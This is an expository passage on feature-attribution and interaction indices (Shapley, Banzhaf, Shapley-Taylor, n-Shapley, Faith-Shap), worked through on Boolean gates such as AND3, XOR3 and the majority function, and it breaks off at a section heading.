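Under the Shapley value, all inputs of a symmetric gate get equal credit (symmetry), and the credits add up to the output with every input on (efficiency). Each input therefore gets that output divided by $n$, whatever the gate does on the other subsets. So each input of AND3, OR3 and XOR3 gets 1/3, though no two of these gates have the same outputs when one or two inputs are on. When inputs have different roles, as in the glove market, the Shapley value also depends on the other rows of the truth table.

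Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018), in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, identify exactly which differences between value functions leave the Shapley value unchanged. Because the Shapley value is linear, two functions give the same credits whenever their difference gives every feature zero. For two inputs, OR minus AND is XOR, whose Shapley values are both 0, so OR and AND give the same credits. Two-input XOR is the smallest of what Béal and colleagues call "dog eat dog" games, in which a coalition produces value only if it contains exactly one member of some group.

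With $v(\varnothing)$ fixed at 0, a value function on $n$ features has $2^n - 1$ free numbers, and the Shapley value reduces them to $n$. With two inputs, this loses one dimension, the multiples of XOR. With three inputs it loses four dimensions, and with ten it loses 1,013 out of 1,023. Any linear rule that assigns one number to each feature loses some information this way, but what it loses depends on the rule. For example, the three-input dog eat dog function, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, gives every input 0 under Shapley but $1/4 - 1/2 = -1/4$ under Banzhaf.

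### Why the four requirements lead to Shapley

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for crediting single features satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Additivity is the part of linearity that requires the credit for the sum of two functions to equal the sum of their credits. Serrano (2007) gives the theorem in this form in *Cooperative Games*. The unanimity functions make the proof short.

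The random-order average satisfies the requirements. In any order, the changes add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none, so the averages have the same total. Swapping two interchangeable features in any order gives an equally likely order, so their averages are equal. A feature that never changes the output adds 0 in every order, so its average is 0. When two functions are added, each feature's average change for the sum is the sum of its average changes for the two functions.

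The requirements determine the credits for a unanimity function multiplied by a number $c$. The features outside $T$ never matter, so they get 0. The $t$ members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal credit. By efficiency the total is $c$, so each member gets $c/t$. Every value function is a sum of such terms, with the Möbius coefficients as the multipliers, so additivity determines its credits too, and these are the Shapley values.

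The multipliers may be negative, as the pair's coefficient is in OR. This matters because game theorists often consider only superadditive games, where two separate groups are worth at least as much together as apart. AND is superadditive, but OR and XOR are not. In both, each switch alone lights the lamp, but using the two together adds nothing in OR and turns the lamp off in XOR. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a simple proof of uniqueness for all games, superadditive or not. He also found that the requirements no longer single out one rule on some narrower classes of games, but modifying one requirement restores uniqueness there.

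Serrano considers additivity the hardest of the requirements to defend as a principle of fairness, and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. The proof uses additivity to derive the split of the negative joint effect in OR from the equal split of the positive one in AND. But the Shapley value can be singled out without it. Serrano also reports a 1985 result by Young that replaces additivity and dummy with marginality, the condition that a player gets the same credit in two games if the player's contributions to all coalitions are the same in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, marginality again leaves only the Shapley value. Someone who rejects the Shapley credits for OR therefore can't object to additivity alone. For a symmetric gate, symmetry and efficiency are enough to determine the credits.

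### What Banzhaf keeps in place of efficiency

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, dummy and linearity but not efficiency, since its credits on AND3 add up to only 3/4. It instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which game theorists credit to Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988). If we merge two features, so that both are present or both are absent, the Banzhaf value of the merged feature equals the sum of their separate values. For example, treating "New York" as one feature of a sentence gives it the sum of the values of "New" and "York".

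To see why it holds, fix the set $S$ of other features that are present. We can go from neither feature to both by adding $i$ and then $j$, or $j$ and then $i$. The separate values of $i$ and $j$ together include all four steps of these two routes, and the steps of each route add up to $v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S)$. The sum is therefore twice that difference, with weight $1/2^{n-1}$. The merged feature has the same difference once, with weight $1/2^{n-2}$ because there is one feature fewer, so the totals are equal.

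Merging inputs 1 and 2 of AND3 leaves a two-input AND gate, in which the merged input gets 1/2 under both values. This equals the sum of the two inputs' separate Banzhaf values, $1/4 + 1/4$, but is less than the sum of their Shapley values, $1/3 + 1/3$. In XOR3, switching two inputs on together flips the output twice, so the merged input never changes the output and gets 0 under both values. The separate Banzhaf values also add up to 0, but the separate Shapley values add up to 2/3, a larger gap than in AND3.

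The property doesn't apply to features left out of the merger, so their credit can change. In XOR3, merging inputs 1 and 2 raises the credit of input 3 from 0 to 1 under Banzhaf and from 1/3 to 1 under Shapley. Anyone who explains a model with either method therefore has to decide first what counts as one feature.

Merging features also gives a derivation of the Banzhaf rule that parallels the Shapley proof. Merging two members of the AND of $t$ features leaves the AND of $t-1$. By symmetry, every member of the larger AND has the same credit, and the merged feature has twice that amount, so each extra member halves the credit per member. In the lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, the dummy requirement gives a feature that always adds the same amount exactly that amount, so a feature that forms the whole function gets 1. After $t-1$ halvings, each member gets $1/2^{t-1}$. This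 derivation uses symmetry for convenience, but *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2012) characterizes the value without it.

With only two features, merging them leaves a single feature that accounts for the entire change in output. The merger property then amounts to efficiency, which also explains why Shapley and Banzhaf agree on AND, OR and XOR.

### Effects that cancel

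Both values give the two switches in XOR zero credit, even though flipping either one always changes the light. Turning on a switch contributes +1 when the other is off and −1 when the other is on, and these cancel because they have equal weight. The dummy requirement guarantees 0 for a feature that never matters, but XOR shows that features that do matter can also get 0.

Computer scientists who study Boolean functions use a different average, in which positive and negative changes do not cancel. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, call a variable pivotal for an input if flipping that variable changes the output. The variable's influence is the fraction of all inputs for which it is pivotal. For a gate with outputs of 0 and 1, this fraction equals the average absolute change in the output.

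| Gate | Banzhaf value, each input | Influence, each input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 |
| AND3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| XOR3 | 0 | 1 |

The columns agree for AND and OR because switching an input on never turns the output off. Marichal and Mathonet note that influence and the Banzhaf value coincide for all such functions, which are called nondecreasing or monotone. XOR isn't monotone, so its positive and negative changes cancel in the Banzhaf value but add up in the influence.

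Influence is better for checking whether a network uses an input at all, because it is 0 only if the input never affects the output. But influences don't divide up the output. In XOR3 they add up to 3, the average number of inputs whose flip would change the output. Influence also can't distinguish AND from OR, because each input has the same influence in both. This makes it fail linearity, since XOR is OR minus AND, but each input's influence in XOR is 1 rather than 0.

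*Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) uses the term "Shapley value" differently from feature attribution. It defines a variable's Shapley value as its influence under a particular distribution of inputs, the Shapley distribution. This influence is a probability and has no sign, so each input of XOR has a value of 1, whereas its signed Shapley value in feature attribution is 0.

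### Credits as the slopes of a linear fit

There is another way to obtain both values, which does not involve orders, coin flips or fairness. Suppose we want to approximate the network by a constant plus one number for each feature present:

$$v(S) \approx c + \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

An exact fit is impossible for AND, OR or XOR, so we choose the numbers that minimize the squared error over all subsets, with some weight on each subset. Tsai and colleagues use this view as the starting point for their own method. If all subsets have equal weight, the slopes $c_i$ are the Banzhaf values. To get the Shapley values, we require an exact fit when no features are present and when all are, and give every other subset the weight

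$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

These weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. For the symmetric gates, the exact fit on the empty and full sets and the symmetry of the inputs already determine the slopes, so the weights on the other subsets make no difference.

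The fits for AND and OR are:

| Features present | AND | Banzhaf fit | Shapley fit | OR | Banzhaf fit | Shapley fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf fits for AND and OR all rise by 1/2 with each added feature. The two Shapley fits are identical, while the two Banzhaf fits differ only in their constants, −1/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR, which are not part of the credits. For XOR, the Banzhaf fit is flat at 1/2. Kang's least-squares fit to the XOR truth table, which gave both inputs a weight of 0, was therefore also a calculation of Banzhaf values.

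The regression explains why the Banzhaf credits are so small for a large AND gate. With ten inputs, the output is 0 on all but one of the 1,024 subsets, so a fit that weights all subsets equally is nearly flat. The Shapley fit must equal 1 at the full set, however large its errors on the subsets in between. On XOR3, this requirement raises its slopes to 1/3, so it predicts 1/3 with one input on and 2/3 with two, where the true outputs are 1 and 0. The Banzhaf fit predicts 1/2 for every subset, so it is always off by 1/2.

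Marichal and Mathonet show that fitting only a single feature and a constant gives that feature the same Banzhaf value. The slope is the average output when the feature is present minus the average output when it is absent. In XOR, the lamp is on half the time whether a given switch is on or off, so knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

The joint effect remains in the errors of these fits. In the equal-weight fit to AND, the true output is 1/4 above the fit when neither or both inputs are present, and 1/4 below it when exactly one is. The errors for OR have the opposite signs, and those for XOR are twice the errors for OR. Adding the errors for neither and both inputs and subtracting the other two, as in the discrete derivative, gives 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR, which are the Möbius coefficients of the pair.

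## How do the Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor interaction indices score a pair?

An interaction index scores sets of features as well as single features, so it can measure a joint effect directly. In a two-input gate, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor indices all give the pair its discrete derivative, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. They agree because there is no third input whose presence could change the pair's effect.

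In AND3, the derivative for inputs 1 and 2 is 0 when input 3 is absent and 1 when it is present, so the pair's score depends on how an index weights these two cases. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices weight them equally and give the pair 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index, when it scores only single features and pairs, gives the case where input 3 is absent twice as much weight as the other, so the pair gets 1/3.

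All three indices count the pair's own Möbius coefficient in full, but they differ in how much they add from the coefficients of larger sets that contain the pair. They therefore agree on every pair if every set of more than two features has a coefficient of zero.

### What the sign means

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of the score's sign. A positive score indicates that the features are complementary, so they do more together than separately, and a negative score indicates that they are redundant. Economists would call the first kind complements, like two switches in series, and the second kind substitutes, like two switches in parallel.

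This reading doesn't quite fit XOR. Complete redundancy gives a score of −1, as in OR, but XOR scores −2 because turning on the second switch also cancels the effect of the first.

The reading also assumes that the features push the output up. For a lamp that is on unless both switches are closed, the pair derivative is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, the same as for OR, although each switch needs the other to turn the lamp off. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found the opposite case in a model that predicts house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the single features had negative scores and most of the influential pairs had positive ones. They classed these pairs as substitutes because the two features together lowered the price by less than the sum of their separate effects. What the sign of a pair's score means therefore depends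 on the signs of the single scores.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Write $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ for the discrete derivative of features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are present and all others are absent. The Shapley interaction index of the pair is

$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

and the Banzhaf interaction index is

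$$I^{\mathrm{Bz}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \Delta_{ij}(T).$$

Guillermo Owen defined the Shapley interaction index for pairs in 1972. According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal), two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger sets. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) gave the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices a common set of axioms.

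The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices use the weights from the Shapley and Banzhaf values, with the pair treated as a single feature. The Shapley index averages the derivative over all orders of the pair and the other $n-2$ features, with the features ahead of the pair present. The Banzhaf index averages it with each of the other features independently present with probability $1/2$. In AND3, input 3 is ahead of the pair in one of the two possible orders, and it is present with probability $1/2$ under the Banzhaf index, so both indices equal $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1/2$.

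In an AND gate with $n$ inputs, a pair's derivative is 1 if all the other inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single object in a random ordering of $n-1$ objects, so the pair's score is the probability that it comes last, $1/(n-1)$. The Banzhaf interaction index includes each of the other $n-2$ inputs with probability $1/2$, so the pair's score is the probability that all of them are included, $1/2^{n-2}$.

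| Inputs of the AND gate | Shapley, each pair | Sum over pairs | Banzhaf, each pair | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 5 | 1/256 | 0.18 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices first differ with four inputs, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values first differ with three, because treating a pair as a single input reduces the number of inputs by one.

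For any value function, linearity turns these results into formulas in the Möbius coefficients, which Grabisch and Roubens also state:

$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-1}, \qquad I^{\mathrm{Bz}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-2}}.$$

In Shapley's glove market, $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$, switches 1 and 2 are in parallel, and switch 3 is in series with them. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give each parallel switch a score of $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ with the series switch, and give the two parallel switches a score of $0 - 1/2 = -1/2$ with each other. The positive scores correctly mark complements and the negative score marks substitutes, which single-feature credits can't do.

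*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimates both indices for models that match images with text, where single-feature values don't capture the interactions between parts of the image and parts of the text. Running such a model on every subset of its features is not feasible, so the method fits a simpler model, usually an ensemble of decision trees, to the original model's outputs on a sample of subsets. It calculates the simpler model's scores exactly and, where it helps, corrects for the difference between the two models.

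### The recursive axiom

The linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms, extended to sets of features, allow many possible weights for the derivatives. Grabisch and Roubens add a recursive axiom to select one choice of weights. For a pair of features $i$ and $j$, it requires the score to equal the value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus the value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. If input 2 of AND3 is always on, AND3 becomes a two-input AND gate, in which input 1 gets 1/2. If input 2 is always off, the output is always 0 and input 1 gets 0. The score for inputs 1 and 2 is therefore 1/2.

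The same axiom extends the scores to larger sets, one feature at a time. In AND3, the pair of inputs 1 and 2 scores 1 when input 3 is always on and 0 when it is always off, so the triple scores 1 − 0 = 1. Once we choose how to score single features, the axiom determines every other score. Starting from the Shapley value gives the Shapley interaction index, and starting from the Banzhaf value gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

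Critics suspect that the axiom was adopted only to make the indices unique. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) records this complaint, and Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom technical and "tailor-made".

Fujimoto and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present, such as any two inputs of AND3. Its score must equal the value of the single feature formed by merging its members. For an AND gate, this gives the pair scores in the table, because merging two inputs leaves an AND gate with one fewer input. Linearity then extends the result to every value function. The condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom under the other axioms, but it is easier to defend. It also makes explicit the assumption behind the 1/2, that a pair should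 be scored as if it were one feature.

### Why the pair scores don't add up to the output

An AND gate with $n$ inputs has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the Shapley pair scores add up to $n/2$, although the output is 1. The definition doesn't make the scores add up to a common total, because each pair's score comes from a different merged gate. In AND3, we merge inputs 1 and 2 for one score and inputs 1 and 3 for another, but input 1 can't be part of both mergers at once.

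The sum has a simple meaning all the same. In the Shapley index, a set of size $t$ contributes $1/(t-1)$ of its coefficient to each pair inside it, and each member of the set belongs to $t-1$ of those pairs. If we add up the scores of all pairs that include feature $i$, every coefficient on a set of two or more features that includes $i$ therefore counts exactly once. This sum is also the difference between the feature's removal credit and its addition credit:

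$$\sum_{j \neq i} I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij} = \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

For an AND gate with two or more inputs, each input's removal credit is 1 and its addition credit is 0, so its Shapley pair scores sum to 1. Adding these sums for all $n$ inputs counts every pair twice, so the total over all pairs is $n/2$. If all of a gate's inputs are interchangeable, each Shapley pair score is the removal credit minus the addition credit, divided by $n-1$.

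The total of $n/2$ is a defect if the scores are meant to divide the output among single features and pairs, because the index then counts the joint effects twice. Even on the two-input gates, the Shapley single and pair scores together add up to 2 for AND, 0 for OR and −2 for XOR, the same incorrect totals that removing one input at a time produces. Grabisch and Roubens, however, treat the score of a single feature as its value. These Shapley values already add up to the output, and the pair scores are extra information about how the features work together.

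### Restoring the total with n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction scores for the largest sets and correct the scores of the smaller ones. The $n$ in the name of their n-Shapley values stands for the maximum order, which is the largest set size that receives a score. At maximum order 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. At maximum order 2, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction score, and each single feature gets

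$$\phi_i - \frac12 \sum_{j \neq i} I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij}.$$

A feature's own score is its Shapley value minus half the score of each pair it belongs to. The two halves subtracted for a pair add up to the pair's score, so the total stays equal to the sum of the Shapley values. In AND3, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and belongs to two pairs that each score 1/2, so its own score is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. The three inputs' scores add up to −1/2 and the three pairs' scores to 3/2, for a total of 1.

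Higher orders follow the same pattern, with the triple's or larger group's score multiplied by the Bernoulli numbers, the first of which are −1/2 and 1/6. When the order rises from 2 to 3 for AND3, the triple gets a score of 1, so each pair's score changes by −1/2 and each single input's score changes by 1/6.

| Maximum order | Each input of AND3 | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
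| 1 | 1/3 | | | 1 |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the scores at the highest order are the Möbius coefficients, for any number of features. They also prove that a lower maximum order is enough if no set larger than that order has a nonzero coefficient. Order 2 therefore returns the exact coefficients for two-input gates, including 0 for each input of AND and 1 for each input of OR and XOR.

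The −1/6 in the second row is hard to interpret on its own. Switching on an input of AND3 never lowers the output, so the negative score can't describe the effect of any single switch. It offsets the pair scores, which add up to more than the gate's output. In an AND gate with ten inputs, the offset is four times the output. Each input gets $1/10 - 1/2 = -0.4$, for a total of −4, while the pairs get a total of 5.

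Changes in the scores from row to row are still useful, because they occur only if the function contains interactions above the lower order. Bordt and von Luxburg used this to compare trained classifiers. A random forest that predicted people's income relied on interactions of very high order. So did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at similar ones, although it tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. Estimating these scores takes a lot of data when the baseline is an average over a data set. With up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

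### The Shapley-Taylor index

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues divides the output among sets of features from the start. It again switches the features on in a random order, but it doesn't glue any of them together. At maximum order 2, it works as follows:

- A single feature gets its addition credit, whatever the order.
- A pair gets the discrete derivative with exactly those features present that come before both of its members, averaged over all orders.

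In AND3, suppose the order is 3, 1, 2. Input 3 comes before both 1 and 2, so the pair {1, 2} gets 1. The other two pairs include input 3, so nothing comes before both of their members. Their derivatives are therefore taken with the remaining input absent, which gives 0. In the same way, every order gives 1 to the pair made up of the last two inputs and 0 to the other pairs. Each pair comes last in a third of the orders, so it gets 1/3, and the single inputs get 0.

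The total is 1 in every order, so it is 1 on average. For an AND gate with $n$ inputs, each pair gets $2/(n(n-1))$. With ten inputs, that is 1/45, compared with 1/9 under the Shapley interaction index.

For any maximum order $k$, sets smaller than $k$ get their Möbius coefficients. Sets of size $k$ get

$$I^{\mathrm{ST}}_{S} = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\Delta_S(T),$$

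where $\Delta_S(T)$ is the discrete derivative for the whole set $S$. With $k = 1$, this is the Shapley value. With $k = 2$ and three inputs, the weights are 2/3 when the third input is absent and 1/3 when it is present, because the third input comes before both members of the pair in a third of the orders.

### The interaction distribution axiom

Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity don't determine these scores. In AND3, they require only that a single score $a$ and a pair score $b$ satisfy $3a + 3b = 1$, which holds for the n-Shapley scores of −1/6 and 1/2 as well as for 0 and 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add the interaction distribution axiom. For the unanimity function of a set $T$, it requires every proper subset of $T$ smaller than the maximum order to get 0. At order 2, the single inputs of AND3 therefore get 0 and the pairs split the whole output equally. Only the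 Shapley-Taylor index satisfies all five axioms.

The axiom keeps joint effects out of the scores of smaller sets. At order 2, a feature's individual score is its effect alone, so each input gets 0 in AND and 1 in OR. But a pair's score combines the pair's own effect with its share of the effects of triples and larger sets. Tsai and colleagues, who proposed the rival index Faith-Shap, object that this favours the largest sets over smaller ones.

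### The link to the Taylor series

A Taylor series expresses the value of a function at one point through its derivatives at another. To apply it to a gate, suppose every input is present independently with probability $p$, and let $g(p)$ be the expected output. Then $g(0)$ is the output with every feature absent and $g(1)$ the output with every feature present. Stopping the series after the first derivative leaves a remainder:

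$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-p)\,g''(p)\,dp.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that, at order 2, the first term is the sum of the single scores and the remainder is the sum of the pair scores. For AND3, $g(p) = p^3$, so $g'(0) = 0$ and each single input scores 0. The second derivative is $6p$, and the integral of $6p(1-p)$ from 0 to 1 is 1, so each of the three pairs scores $1/3$.

We can relate the three indices using the same probability $p$. Let $D_{ij}(p)$ be the pair's expected discrete derivative when each other feature is present with probability $p$.

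| Index | Score of the pair | AND3, where $D_{ij}(p) = p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | $D_{ij}(1/2)$ | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction | $\int_0^1 D_{ij}(p)\,dp$ | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | $\int_0^1 2(1-p)\,D_{ij}(p)\,dp$ | 1/3 |

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves the formula in the second row for sets of any size and uses it to compute the scores for tree models. The factor $2(1-p)$ in the last row gives more weight to cases in which few other features are present. Because of this weighting, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each pair 1/3 in AND3 but −2/3 in OR3, whereas each of the other two indices gives AND and OR scores of equal size and opposite sign.

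### A linear function with a joint term

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with the Shapley interaction index on two functions. The first is

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

Suppose three inputs each have their own term with coefficient 1 and share a joint term with coefficient $c$. One might expect each input to score 1 and the three pairs to share $c$ equally. Shapley-Taylor gives these scores at order 2, with $c/3$ for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, a total of $3c/2$. Rescaling can't fix this in general, because a joint term of $t$ inputs adds $t/2$ times its coefficient to the pairs' total.

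The paper also applies the n-Shapley correction at order 2, which subtracts half of each pair score from the single scores. Each input's Shapley value is $1 + c/3$, and half the sum of its two pair scores is $c/2$, so its corrected score is $1 - c/6$. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) If $c = 12$, each input gets −1 and each pair gets 6. The total of 15 is correct, but the inputs have negative scores even though adding an input always increases the function's value.

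This is a fair complaint about the single scores. It is a weaker argument for $c/3$ over $c/2$, because it relies on the expectation that the joint term should go entirely to the pairs, which is the interaction distribution axiom applied to an example.

### The majority function

The second function outputs 1 when at least half of the inputs are on. With three inputs, that means two or three, and the function is

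$$x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unexpected, since the output is 1 exactly when at least two inputs are on. Each pair acts as an AND gate when the third input is off and as an OR gate when it is on. The derivative is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the average is 0. The Banzhaf interaction index also gives 0.

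The Shapley pair scores are 0 for any majority function with more than two inputs because the removal and addition credits are both 0, which makes their difference 0. Removing one input from the full set leaves the majority in place, and adding one input to the baseline doesn't create a majority. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a score of 0 means only that the features' simultaneous interaction is zero on average, so the features may still interact.

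A more basic objection is that one signed number can't describe two features that complement each other in some contexts and are redundant in others. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that signed pair scores conflate redundancy, synergy and the unique contribution of each feature. They illustrate this with a three-input XOR and propose estimating the three quantities separately for each feature.

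For the majority function, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each pair $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-1) = 1/3$ and each single input 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the output depends entirely on inputs acting together. But AND3 gets the same scores, although it outputs 1 only when all three inputs are on and the majority function needs only two. For three interchangeable inputs, the single scores depend only on the output with one input on, and efficiency then determines the pair scores from the output with all three on, so the output with two inputs on has no effect. The Shapley interaction index distinguishes the two functions, giving each pair 1/2 for AND3 and 0 for majority.

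The Shapley interaction index gives the triple in the three-input majority function a score of $1 - 3 = -2$, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call "non-intuitive". They also show that the sum of the index's scores over all sets alternates in sign and grows without limit as inputs are added, even though the output stays at 1. The full set's score follows the same pattern, with −2 for three inputs, 6 for five and −20 for seven. But these scores are Möbius coefficients, and Shapley-Taylor gives the full set the same scores if its maximum order is high enough to include it. At order 3, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair in the three-input majority function 1 and the triple −2, which adds up to the correct output of 1. The Shapley interaction index also gives the triple −2, but it gives each pair 0 and each single input 1/3, for a total of −1.

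## How does Faith-Shap score a pair?

At maximum order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each input of AND3 a score of 0 and each pair a score of 1/3. When two inputs are on and the third is off, these scores add up to 1/3, but the gate outputs 0. Tsai and colleagues designed Faith-Shap to keep such errors small. Its scores are the ones whose sums come closest to the network's output over all subsets of the features.

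With single features only, this is the regression that produces the Shapley value. Faith-Shap adds a term $E_T$ for every set $T$ up to the maximum order $k$ and minimizes

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E_T\Bigr)^2,$$

while requiring an exact fit on the empty set and on the full set. The subset weights $\mu(S)$ are the ones from the Shapley regression. The exact fit on the full set makes the scores add up to the output, so efficiency is built in.

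### AND3 by hand

Let $a$ be the score of each input of AND3 and $b$ the score of each pair. The scores predict $a$ when one input is on, $2a+b$ when two are on, and $3a+3b$ when all three are on. The last number must equal 1, so $b = 1/3 - a$, and the prediction for two inputs becomes $a + 1/3$. The true output is 0 with one or two inputs on. With three features, the Shapley weights are the same for subsets of either size, and there are three subsets of each, so we only have to minimize

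$$a^2 + \left(a + \tfrac13\right)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a = -1/6$, which gives $b = 1/2$.

| Inputs on | AND3 | Sum of Shapley-Taylor scores | Sum of Faith-Shap scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact with one input on and has an error of 1/3 with two. Faith-Shap has an error of 1/6 in both cases, which reduces the total squared error from 1/3 to 1/6.

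An AND input gets a negative score because of this trade-off. Lowering each input's Shapley-Taylor score by $d$ and raising each pair's score by $d$ keeps the total at 1. With two inputs on, the prediction includes two input scores but only one pair score, so it falls by $d$, from 1/3 towards the correct 0. With one input on, it also falls by $d$, but from the correct 0 to a negative number. The two errors are equal in size at $d = 1/6$, so each input scores −1/6, which partly offsets the pair's score when only two inputs are on.

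### The closed form

Tsai and colleagues solve the regression for any value function. In Möbius coefficients, with $s$ and $t$ for the sizes of $S$ and $T$, the score of a set $S$ is

$$E_S = m(S) + \sum_{T \supset S,\ t>k} c_{s,t}\, m(T), \qquad c_{s,t} = (-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{\binom{k+s-1}{k}\binom{t-s-1}{k-s}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k}}.$$

Each set keeps its own coefficient and receives a share $c_{s,t}$, possibly negative, of the coefficients of sets that are too large for the explanation to list. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, derive this form of the shares and tabulate them. At order 2, the formula reduces to

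$$E_i = -\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}\,m(T), \qquad E_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{6}{t(t+1)}\,m(T).$$

For $t = 3$ the shares are −1/6 and 1/2, as in the hand calculation. These are also the n-Shapley scores of AND3, and Faith-Shap and n-Shapley agree at order 2 on every function of three features. They start to differ at four features, as the scores for larger AND gates show.

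| Inputs of the AND gate | Faith-Shap, input | Faith-Shap, pair | n-Shapley, input | n-Shapley, pair | Shapley-Taylor, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −1/5 | 3/10 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | −8/55 | 3/55 | −2/5 | 1/9 | 1/45 |

With ten inputs, the negative input scores add up to about −1.5 under Faith-Shap and −4 under n-Shapley. For $n$ inputs, the Faith-Shap total is $-2(n-2)/(n+1)$, which never falls below −2, while the n-Shapley total keeps getting more negative as the gate gains inputs.

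If no set larger than the maximum order has a nonzero coefficient, the sum in the closed form is empty, and the scores reproduce $v$ exactly. *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on computing the scores faster, restates this property. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all coincide in that case. The three methods therefore give the same order-2 scores for AND, OR and XOR with two inputs. They differ only in how they distribute the effects of sets larger than the maximum order.

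A pair's order-2 score is also an average of its discrete derivatives. If each other feature is present with probability $p$, and $D_{ij}(p)$ is the pair's expected derivative, then

$$E_{ij} = \int_0^1 6p(1-p)\,D_{ij}(p)\,dp.$$

The factor $6p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and gives equal weight to cases where few other features are present and cases where many are, whereas the Shapley-Taylor factor $2(1-p)$ gives more weight to cases with few. For AND3, $D_{ij}(p) = p$ and the integral is again 1/2.

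### What makes the index unique

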